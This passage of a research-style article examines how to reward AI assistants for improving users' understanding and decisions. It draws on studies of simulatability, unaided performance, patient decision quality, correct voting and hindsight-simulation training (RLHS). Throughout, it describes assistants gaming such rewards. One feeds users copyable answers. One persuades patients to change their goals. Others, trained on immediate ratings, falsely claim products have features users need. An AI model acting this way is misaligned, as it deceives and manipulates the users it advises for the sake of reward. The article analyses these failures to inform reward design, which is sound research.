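Nadia does well on the first two methods because the assistant had already done the work they measure. She fails the third, but she could have passed it by repeating the assistant if it had happened to mention that some owners would sell and that this depends on who owns the flats. Training an assistant on the three-feature score would soon teach it to give users a mechanism and an exception to copy, because doing so raises its reward. Giving no credit for anything that appears in the assistant's replies would be a crude remedy, since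 Tom may have learned his best point from the assistant and would lose credit for understanding it.

The transfer test is harder to pass by copying because the new case arrives after the conversation. It also gives Nadia another chance to show what she understood. If she understood the issue but copied the summary because she was in a hurry, she can still work out what the revision changes. Copying stays harder only while the assistant can't predict the new case. If a developer reuses a handful of revisions throughout training, the assistant can teach users the answers to those.

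### Predicting the assistant is different from understanding the topic

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have a score that resembles a transfer test. Simulatability measures how much better a reader predicts a model's answers to new questions after seeing its explanation of an earlier answer:

Δ = prediction score with the explanation − prediction score without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied this test to three small language models answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They built 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The reader, itself a language model, saw a small model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other, first without an explanation and then with one. No people took part, so the test measures how useful an explanation is to a language model.

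The model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. A justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Pointing out the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points when the explanation used a stiff, fixed template. When a language model rewrote the most influential evidence as fluent prose, which readers tend to like, the gain was only about 2 points.

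In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a training reward. They asked a model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as requests that elicit hate speech, and separately gave it a request of that type to answer. Several language models scored how well the response matched the description, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring descriptions more likely. After training, another model that read the descriptions predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%.

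This does train on what a reader can predict, but the reader is predicting the model's behavior. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. An explanation that states this rule would be excellent by their standard, even though the rule is a poor one. Similarly, a voter might learn from an assistant's explanation that it always sides with tenants, and then predict its verdict on every new proposal without knowing anything about housing. To score understanding of rent control, a developer would have to compare the voter's predictions with what happened in cities the voter hadn't read about, instead of with the model's answers, and any records of those outcomes would amount to an answer key.

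### What people can do once the assistant is gone

Experimenters have recently begun to take the assistant away and test what people can do alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing a single word. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

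People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout (d = −0.45). They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%. Part of this gap is an artefact of how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak solvers with the AI could reach that mark by copying from it. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI but only 6 of the 191 in the group with it.

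In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had access to the AI. Among the 585 who remained, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. This is the better estimate of the effect. The third experiment found the same general pattern in reading comprehension. The results for the second experiment depended heavily on how people said they had used the assistant:

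| Group | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but didn't use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

The groups started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the decline. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some who skipped a problem may have been able to solve it, and a transfer test counts that lack of effort as a lack of understanding.

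*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence of harm. Its 124 participants ordered six objects using five logical clues before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could reveal the position of one object by accepting a small penalty. In the final round, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 placed by those who hadn't. This comparison again depends on who chose to ask for help. In the randomly assigned groups, people who could get help for a small penalty improved less than people who couldn't get any, but the difference was significant only at the loose 10% level. All groups ended equally accurate, but the small-penalty group was slower.

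Two other results from the same experiment are useful for designing a reward. AI users did better with help than they would alone, which is a reason to score people after the help ends. And once Wu and colleagues controlled for initial ability and independent effort, the number of requests for help no longer predicted how much people's ability grew, but the time they spent working on a puzzle before asking did.

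In October 2026 Li and colleagues studied what people say to an assistant while they work. In the study, 250 of the participants played the last moves of a Connect Four or Othello game with an AI coach that knew the best next move, and they could talk to it as they liked. They then played similar positions alone. Those who had thought aloud tended to do better alone (a correlation of +0.36, on a scale from −1 to +1), and those who had asked directly for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Unaided play also tended to be better when the coach had explained the current position (+0.23) and worse when it had given the next move (−0.24).

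These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in performance. They are also observational, and people who can put their thinking into words may simply be better players, although the researchers excluded those who already seemed skilled. A developer could easily count the turns in which users explain their thinking, but an assistant rewarded for eliciting them might get users to talk more without improving their understanding.

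Test results can depend heavily on whether students can use an assistant during the test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records of ordinary study on ALEKS, a mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide margin of error (2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests, those relative odds rose by 85%. The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns rather than observing it. Still, if a developer sent transfer questions to users at home, users could easily have the assistant answer them, and the scores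 would not measure what the users understand.

Results from courses are also mixed. In a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, which may explain the lower grades better than anything the tutor told them.

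Nearly all these tasks had known answers. Fractions have correct solutions, the logic puzzles had one valid order, and a computer can calculate the best move in an endgame. The tasks also test a skill that improves with practice, so an assistant that does the practice for users obviously harms their learning. A voter weighing up rent control, by contrast, is mostly trying to find relevant considerations and connect them, and an assistant that supplies those considerations may give the voter more to reason about.

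*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), the study closest to that situation, found a benefit. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students with AI also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

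Anyone designing a reward for unaided performance would therefore need to judge what users should be able to do alone. Someone considering knee surgery has no reason to practise looking up complication rates, and an assistant that withheld them to build the patient's skills would be unhelpful. The patient does need to be able to reason alone about what to do if physiotherapy fails, because that decision may come up in a surgeon's office months later.

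### When ChatGPT and training in reasoning win on different scores

Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan ran a trial with OpenAI, published in August 2026, that compared two kinds of help on an open-ended task. Asirvatham and colleagues asked 1,053 first-year students to write up to 180 words of advice on how to make the university's merchandise shop better known and more used among alumni. They randomly assigned 13 whole classes to receive access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training was a short game with questions and feedback, in which students practised laying out causes and effects, saying why each link holds, and stating when it might fail. Students who weren't assigned the training played the game without the instruction or feedback.

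Master's students graded each text from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and use of the shop. The researchers also measured how closely each text resembled three experts' recommendations, and scored the reasoning and the variety of ideas separately. Effects are relative to students who received neither kind of help, whose average grade was about 2.09. SD stands for standard deviations.

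| Score | ChatGPT alone | Causal training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the advice | +0.86 points | Slightly lower |
| Likeness to experts' advice | Higher | No clear change |
| Coherent logic | about +0.45 SD | about +0.15 SD |
| Mechanisms | No gain | about +0.55 SD |
| Falsifiability | No gain | about +0.85 SD |
| Variety of ideas within a text | Small gain | about +0.5 SD |
| Difference from other students' ideas | No clear change | Higher |

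ChatGPT helps more than the training if texts are judged by grades or likeness to experts, and on those measures the training doesn't help. The training is much better for mechanisms, falsifiability and originality. Texts that named mechanisms or conditions for failure tended to get lower grades, as did texts whose main idea was unusual, so the grading penalized some of what the training taught. The graders' rubric was about awareness and use, and a sentence on when a plan might not work improves neither.

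Combining ChatGPT with the training preserved the benefits of each. Students who received both earned grades similar to those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were as varied as those of students with the training alone. Bocconi University stresses that trained students kept using causal reasoning when they had AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) concludes that a polished final answer now reveals less about what a student understands. OpenAI has an interest in the result and employs some of the researchers, but this conclusion does little to promote its product as a teacher.

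About half of ChatGPT's advantage remained after the researchers allowed for coherence, number of ideas and features of the writing, so it wasn't merely a matter of style. The training's advantage may be less impressive than it looks in the table. The researchers had told trained students to use the methods from the game, so their reasoning scores partly reflect following instructions. Nobody tested the students afterwards without ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether students with access to it had learned what made their advice better or had only handed it in.

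## Judging a decision by the user's own goals

A patient can reason well about knee surgery and still end up with a treatment that doesn't suit them. Medical researchers detect this by checking whether the patient understood the options and whether the choice fits what the patient cares about, which doesn't require anyone to agree on which treatment is better. The evidence in this section covers only measurement, since none of the studies trained an AI system on the scores.

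### Scoring a choice in four steps

Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, divide decision quality into how well patients understand their options and how well the treatment they get reflects their goals. They leave out how the treatment turns out, because the result of choosing between two reasonable treatments depends partly on chance, and the choice should be judged by the odds at the time it was made.

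The measurement has four steps:

1. Test the patient's knowledge of the key facts. Feeling well informed doesn't count.
2. Ask about the patient's goals, for example by having them rate the importance of relieving pain or avoiding surgery from 0 to 10.
3. Record which option the patient chooses or receives.
4. Compute concordance, the match between the goals and the option.

Although the patient supplies the reference for the last step, the first step still needs one from experts. In *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) tested a questionnaire for people considering a joint replacement. It asks, for instance, how many people in 100 have a serious complication within three months of the operation. The researchers dropped one question because only 43% of doctors and nurses answered it correctly. On the remaining eight,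 the doctors and nurses averaged 78%, and patients who had already made their decision averaged 61%.

The simplest way to compute concordance is to ask patients which treatment they prefer and compare that with the one they get. Researchers combine this with the knowledge test in a single score for hip and knee arthritis:

score = 1 if knowledge is above 60% and the patient received the preferred treatment

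score = 0 otherwise

A patient who answers four of five questions correctly and prefers physiotherapy scores 1 if they get it and 0 if they have surgery. A developer could average these scores over users and use the result as a reward straight away.

The pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. *Measure Worksheet 2958*, from the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health-care quality, sets it at "60% or higher". On a test of five right-or-wrong questions, that means three correct answers, whereas "above 60%" would require four. *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, a survey at four hospitals, used 60% for joint replacements but only 40% for spinal surgery. A pass mark also gives an assistant no reason to teach users more once they reach it.

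Patients who are unsure what they prefer score 0, however much they know. An assistant trained on this score could gain by pushing undecided users towards any firm preference. The National Quality Forum's version also leaves out patients who wanted an operation and never got one, because it covers only people who had surgery.

### Predicting the matching treatment from goals

A stated preference for surgery may simply repeat what the surgeon recommended. Older instruments avoid asking for it and work out from the patient's goals which treatment would fit. In the arthritis study, 382 patients rated seven goals, and the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result. In simplified form, the model is

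log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b₇g₇

where p is the predicted probability of surgery, each g is the patient's rating of one goal, and each b is the weight of that goal. The method picks the weights that best predict which patients had surgery. The full model also includes the joint affected and characteristics such as age. If p is above 0.5, surgery counts as the matching treatment.

Only two goals clearly helped predict treatment. Each extra point for "not be limited in what you can do" multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58, and each extra point for avoiding surgery multiplied them by 0.81. If a patient has a predicted probability of surgery of 0.74 and their rating for avoiding surgery rises from 2 to 8, the odds are multiplied by 0.81⁶, or about 0.28. The probability falls to 0.45, so surgery is no longer the matching treatment.

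By this method, 73% of patients had received the matching treatment. These patients were more confident in their decision than the others (8.7 against 8.0 out of 10), and more of them would definitely make it again (68% against 52%). But 61% of the sample had surgery, so predicting surgery for everyone would have given a concordance of 61% without using anyone's goals.

Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, found 89% concordance between treatment and goals among breast cancer patients who had chosen between removing the breast and removing only the tumour. Patients whose treatment matched their goals were no more confident than the others and had no less regret. The researchers note that the concordance score reflects how well the model fits the observed choices, and that it applies to groups.

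A model fitted to past decisions can hide bad advice. If the surgeons at a hospital regularly talked people who wanted to avoid surgery into having it, a model fitted to that hospital's records would count those operations as matches. Fitting the model to other patients would help, but whether a user's decision counted as a match would then depend on the average weight those patients gave each goal. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may weigh the goals differently. The patients in their study also reported their goals about a year after deciding, when they already knew how the treatment had gone.

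### What decision aids change

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that describes the options and their benefits and harms, and helps people work out which features matter most to them. It is the closest medical equivalent of an assistant that informs people without recommending anything. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a review for the research network Cochrane, combines 209 randomized trials that had 107,698 participants in total. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or no information.

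| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials measuring it | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +11.9 points out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret | No difference | 22 | High |

The evidence is weakest on concordance, the outcome that matters most here. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates confidence in that result as only moderate because so few of the trials reported it. Jordan's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (2024) says that no trial measured whether people got the health outcomes they had wanted. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Shared Decision-Making Tied to Better Outcomes in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* reports that informed, patient-centred decisions, which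 are good by this standard, predicted small health improvements for knee patients, although people who decide well may differ from others in many ways.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 earlier reviews and found no two identical definitions, even of the same concept. In one of those reviews, 60 of 86 trials tested knowledge but only 13 checked whether people's choices matched their values. Researchers measured anywhere from immediately after the decision to more than a year later, and often wrote their own questionnaires even when validated ones existed. The 1.75 figure therefore combines results from studies that may have used different definitions of a match.

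The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, one of the most common instruments, counts a choice about a screening test as informed if the person knows enough and either wants the test and has it, or doesn't want it and declines. Knowledge and attitude are each scored on a scale and then divided into two categories at a cut-off, so a one-point difference on either scale can change a choice from informed to uninformed. One of the reviews covered by Sprosen and colleagues criticizes the measure because studies use different cut-offs and because it doesn't assess how people deliberated.

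Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) used the combined score in a Danish arthritis trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons to use a decision aid during consultations or to consult as usual. The 581 patients took the knowledge test and stated their preferred treatment a week after their consultations, and the researchers later checked which treatment they had received.

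| | With decision aid | Usual consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Met the combined score | 43% | 44% |
| Well informed | 58% | 58% |
| Received preferred treatment | 71% | 74% |
| Preferred surgery | 65% | 76% |
| Scheduled for surgery at the start | 65% | 87% |

The scores were almost the same, yet fewer patients in the decision-aid group wanted surgery and far fewer had it scheduled. The combined score can't detect this difference if preferences and treatments change together. The aid may have helped some patients realize that they didn't want an operation. But surgeons knew which group they were in and enrolled their own patients. Knee patients in the decision-aid group also rated their health better (a median of 65 out of 100, against 50), so they may have had less need of surgery. Asking patients their preferences before the consultation would have helped to separate the two explanations,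 but nobody did. Pedersen and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

### Correct voting

Political scientists have a similar measure. In *Voting Correctly* (1997), Lau and Redlawsk proposed that people vote correctly if they choose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. Full information is a demanding standard, but it is politically neutral because two people with different values can vote for opposing candidates and both be correct.

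*Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2012), a book chapter, describes two ways to measure whether people vote correctly by their own standards. In an experiment, voters can learn more about the candidates after voting and then judge whether they chose correctly. In a survey, researchers calculate from each voter's views and priorities which candidate would suit that voter best. Experiments from 1997 suggested that people vote correctly most of the time, and that survey data predict voters' own judgments reasonably well.

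The calculation has drawn the most criticism. A critique published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015) objects that researchers have to work out how heavily each voter weighs each issue. It suggests showing voters two sets of policies without candidate or party names, asking which they prefer, and comparing the answer with their actual vote. This leaves the weighing to the voter, but it would also mark people wrong for choosing a candidate they consider more honest or competent.

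Circumstances that an adviser can't control also affect the result. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013), which covers 69 elections, found that several features of the political system mattered even more than voters' sophistication, experience and motivation. An assistant's average score would therefore depend partly on where its users live, so a developer would have to compare assistants within the same election.

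Concordance is harder to compute for the voter considering rent control than for the patient. Suppose the voter mainly wants newcomers to find flats more easily. To determine which vote fits that goal, someone has to forecast how the cap would affect the supply of flats. If the assistant makes the forecast, it is rewarded whenever the voter acts on that forecast. Letting voters judge their own vote after further reading avoids the forecast, but whoever selects the reading then has much the same influence.

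### When the assistant changes the goals

Concordance has two sides, so an assistant can raise it by changing either the choice or the goal. Suppose 100 patients with knee arthritis consult an assistant. Beforehand, 40 say that getting back to their usual activities matters most, which we'll assume fits surgery. The other 60 say that avoiding an operation matters most, which fits physiotherapy. Compare three assistants:

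- The reserved assistant answers questions and volunteers nothing.
- The pushy assistant recommends surgery to everyone and keeps returning to how much people miss when they can't walk far.
- The informative assistant mentions that most people are back to their usual activities three to nine months after surgery. This changes the minds of 18 patients who had wanted to avoid an operation because they expected recovery to take years.

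The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same in a real trial.

| Patients | Reserved | Pushy | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted activity, chose surgery | 32 | 38 | 36 |
| Wanted activity, chose physiotherapy | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Wanted to avoid surgery, chose physiotherapy | 45 | 10 | 38 |
| Still wanted to avoid surgery, but chose it | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Changed their goal to activity and chose surgery | 0 | 45 | 18 |
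| **Concordance with goals stated afterwards** | **77** | **93** | **92** |
| **Concordance with goals stated beforehand** | **77** | **48** | **74** |

If the developer asks about goals after the conversation, the pushy assistant scores highest, because it has persuaded 45 people to adopt a goal that fits its recommendation. Adding a knowledge test doesn't solve the problem, because the pushy assistant need not say anything false, and people can learn the key facts from someone who is trying to persuade them. If 80% of patients pass in each group, whether or not their choices match their goals, the reserved assistant scores about 62 and the pushy one about 74.

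Asking beforehand exposes the pushy assistant, whose score drops to 48. It is also practical. Boersma, Kortlever and colleagues (2020) asked 143 patients about their preferences both before and after they saw an orthopaedic surgeon, in *The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions*. Trials that use the combined score tend to ask only afterwards, as the Danish researchers did. Under the protocol for a German trial, *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, patients also state their preference straight after the consultation.

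But scoring against the earlier goals ranks the informative assistant below the reserved one. The 18 patients who learned that recovery is quicker than they had feared count as mismatches, even though good advice should correct such fears. Training on this score would reward an assistant for leaving people's mistaken fears uncorrected.

Part of the problem is that "avoid surgery" is barely a goal. It is an opinion about one of the options, usually based on something else, such as a fear of pain or of a long absence from work. If a patient says beforehand that they can't miss more than six months of work, new facts about recovery may change which treatment serves that goal, but they don't change the goal. Questions about goals of this kind would let the informative assistant correct mistakes without losing reward.

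But such goals may be harder to use. In Sepucha and colleagues' data, the wish to avoid surgery was one of the two goals that clearly predicted treatment, while the wish to avoid a long recovery had little effect after adjusting for the other goals. Patients' ratings of the recovery goal were also the least stable when they retook the questionnaire four to six weeks later. And 77% of patients gave "not be limited in what you can do" the full 10 points, so a grader can learn little from that rating about what they would give up for it.

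The questions can also influence people. *The Meaning of Screening* (Riches, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied an app about prenatal screening that asks users about their values before giving them any information. None of the 17 women interviewed mentioned these questions until the interviewers asked about them. Users then said the questions had introduced them to new perspectives and let them see the later information differently. That may well be good for users, but a developer should at least keep the wording fixed and not let the assistant being trained ask the questions, since it could use them to start persuading users early.

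A developer could also compare the assistant with a neutral decision aid. If the aid leads 18 of the 60 patients who wanted to avoid surgery to change their goal, and the pushy assistant leads 45 to change it, the difference of 27 roughly measures persuasion that the facts don't account for. The comparison requires assigning patients at random to the aid or the assistant, and it works only for groups, because nobody can tell which individuals would have changed their minds anyway. It also lets whoever wrote the decision aid determine how much change is reasonable.

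Waiting before asking users about their goals again is less promising. Sepucha and colleagues describe a dispute over when to measure. Some researchers want measurements before and immediately after people use a decision aid, because hindsight distorts later answers. Others expect people to keep reinterpreting a decision after making it, and want to measure that. A patient talked into surgery may come to value what the operation gave them, and their goals will then match the treatment even if the advice was unfair.

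### When better advice makes people stop looking

Advice also affects how much people find out for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show mathematically that accurate advice can lead to worse decisions for this reason. Their model assumes a perfectly rational person who neither misunderstands the advice nor trusts it too much. This person receives the advice, decides how much time or effort to spend finding out more, and then acts.

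In the main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have one of three conditions. Not treating is worth 0 in every case.

| Condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Treating without further information would be worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 on average, so the doctor wouldn't do it. Without advice, the doctor finds some tests worth running, and they raise the average value of the decision to 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing leaves a net value of 0.120.

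Now an AI system tells the doctor, with perfect accuracy, whether the case is severe. If it is, the doctor treats, which adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 to the average value of the decision. If it isn't, the patient has a one-in-three chance of being low risk and a two-in-three chance of being harmed by treatment. The possible gain is too small to justify any tests, so the doctor neither tests nor treats. The average value falls from 0.364 to 0.300, and the low-risk patients whom the tests would have identified miss out on treatment.

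Still more informative advice eventually reverses the loss. The figures below follow from the way Chen and colleagues construct their proof:

| Advice | Average value of the decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.364 |
| Half the time, reveals whether the case is severe | 0.332 |
| Always reveals whether the case is severe | 0.300 |
| Always reveals that, and half the time the exact condition | 0.450 |
| Always reveals the exact condition | 0.600 |

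The loss requires at least three possible conditions. With only two, Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average value of the decision, because everything the doctor could learn bears on the same question. With three, advice can settle one question but make the doctor think another is no longer worth investigating. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the value of decisions, since people then absorb more of it and check less for themselves.

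The doctor's net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor no longer has to run tests. The doctor would probably rate the advice highly, even though its score for decision quality would fall. How much the lower score matters depends on who bears the loss. Here the doctor saves the effort, but the patient misses a useful treatment. Someone deciding about their own knee might reasonably accept a slightly worse decision in return for less reading.

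Advice can also make people think harder. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They judged the physicians' choices against the consensus of five experts who had scored every possible treatment in advance, and patients' goals played no role. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment, and a few wrote that the advice had made them reassess the case.

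Unaided physicians reached 47.1%, which was not significantly different statistically from the group given recommendations. The physicians also worked from prepared case descriptions, so the experiment tested whether they reconsidered the evidence they had, while the model is about whether people seek more. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests and searches alongside final choices. A developer could use such records to notice when patients stop asking their surgeon questions, but rewarding the number of questions would be a mistake, because an assistant could increase it by being vague.

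## Ratings given after the user has seen the consequences

In hindsight feedback, the user acts on the advice, sees real or simulated consequences, and only then rates the assistant, whereas concordance scores a patient's choice regardless of how it turned out. Researchers have trained assistants on hindsight ratings, but in simulated shops and similar settings where a hidden table showed which choices were good. Most of the evidence on how luck, bias and adaptation would affect the ratings comes from studies of human judgement that didn't train any models.

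### How hindsight simulation works

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In the shopping version, it works like this:

1. A shopper, played by a language model during training, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The shopper buys one of them or leaves with nothing.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, generates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed.
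4. The shopper sees the outcome and only then judges the assistant, usually by comparing it with another shop's.
5. Training makes the preferred replies more likely, as in ordinary RLHF.

Ordinary RLHF skips the simulated outcome, so the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess depends on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two resulting values. In simplified form,

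foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and U(s) is how well the shopper's decision would turn out in that state. The only difference is in the probabilities. The rater's beliefs after the conversation supply b(s), while the world model supplies w(s).

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and the world model gives the cheapest one a 10% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

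| What the assistant does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is 8K, so the shopper is 95% sure and buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 |
| Says it probably isn't, so the shopper buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Lying raises the assistant's rating under foresight and lowers it under hindsight. Hindsight has this effect only if the world model has no access to the conversation. Otherwise the false claim could raise the world model's own estimate, and lying would again raise the rating. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Its estimate for the television may still be wrong, but the assistant's claims to the shopper can't make it more wrong. The rater sees both the conversation and the outcome, so a charming manner can still raise the rating.

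The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a month, γ is 0.9 and monthly rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 at N = 0, about 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. An operation can bring weeks of pain before any benefit, so ratings after one month might favour physiotherapy even for patients who would eventually do better with surgery. The result for raters' choices also assumes that they judge what they have seen correctly, apart from random errors.

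### What the shopping tests found

Liang and colleagues tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each case the assistant could see a table of three options with eight features each, some of them unspecified. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask. The researchers scored the user's decision by a fixed rule, which they call true utility:

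U = 0 if the user chooses nothing

U = −1 if the chosen option lacks the required feature

U = lowest price of a suitable option / price paid, otherwise

If two televisions meet the requirement, at $1,400 and $1,750, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the dearer one 0.8.

The assistants were small Llama models, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the simulated user and the world model. The table shows results for one assistant in the shopping setting, with ratings rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

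| Trained on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced an assistant that simulated shoppers rated highly, although they would have done better to buy nothing. *Machine Bullshit*, a later paper by the same team, measured how such training changed an assistant's claims. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Assistants giving open-ended advice often lack information too, and a hindsight rating can correct their guesses only if somebody can find out what happened.

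Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, each of whom did one of ten shopping tasks and chose questions from a short menu. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether the product they had chosen met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Ordinary feedback | RLHS |
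|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer RLHS. The other differences are large and come from real people, although all the training feedback came from the simulated user. But the tasks were artificial, and the only "consequence" was a message about a product nobody was going to use.

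The researchers could check their method against the table of features, an answer key that the user couldn't see. No such key exists for the patient's choice between surgery and physiotherapy.

Hindsight ratings also reward good choices whether or not users understand them. An assistant that says only "buy option C" gets the top rating if C is the cheapest suitable television. A developer who wants users to understand their choices would have to test their understanding separately.

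### How many users it takes to average out luck

Suppose surgery gives patients with certain goals a good result 80% of the time, and physiotherapy 70% of the time. One assistant leads such patients to surgery and another leads them to physiotherapy. A fifth of the surgery patients will do badly even though they chose well.

If a developer compares one patient from each assistant, only the surgery patient does well in 24% of pairs (0.8 × 0.3), and only the physiotherapy patient does well in 14% (0.2 × 0.7). In the rest, both get the same result. So when the results differ, the patient who got the worse advice does better 37% of the time.

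Averaging over many patients solves this, and a standard formula gives the number needed:

n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

Here n is the number of users per assistant, d is the true difference between the averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of individual results. With that many users, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Users per assistant |
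|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings in the RLHS study, 3.71 against 2.65 | about 25 |
| Good results in 80% of cases against 70% | about 290 |
| The same spread of ratings as in RLHS, but averages 0.1 apart | about 2,800 |
| Good results in 80% of cases against 78% | about 6,500 |

The shopping study needed few people because the ordinary assistant was so bad. Two competent advisers would differ far less, so comparing them would take more people. Luck in the outcomes doesn't bias training, but it does mean that more ratings are needed, which is especially a problem if each one takes months to arrive.

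Simulation takes fewer resources because a world model can play out the same decision hundreds of times, and it can also hold luck constant. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) holds luck constant while training a model to run a simulated business. The simulator restores the business to a given morning, about two or three months in, and runs four continuations that face the same random events from then on, so any difference between them comes from the decisions. The model makes those decisions itself, so there is no user to inform, but a developer could apply the same method to simulated patients.

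### Raters who know how the story ended

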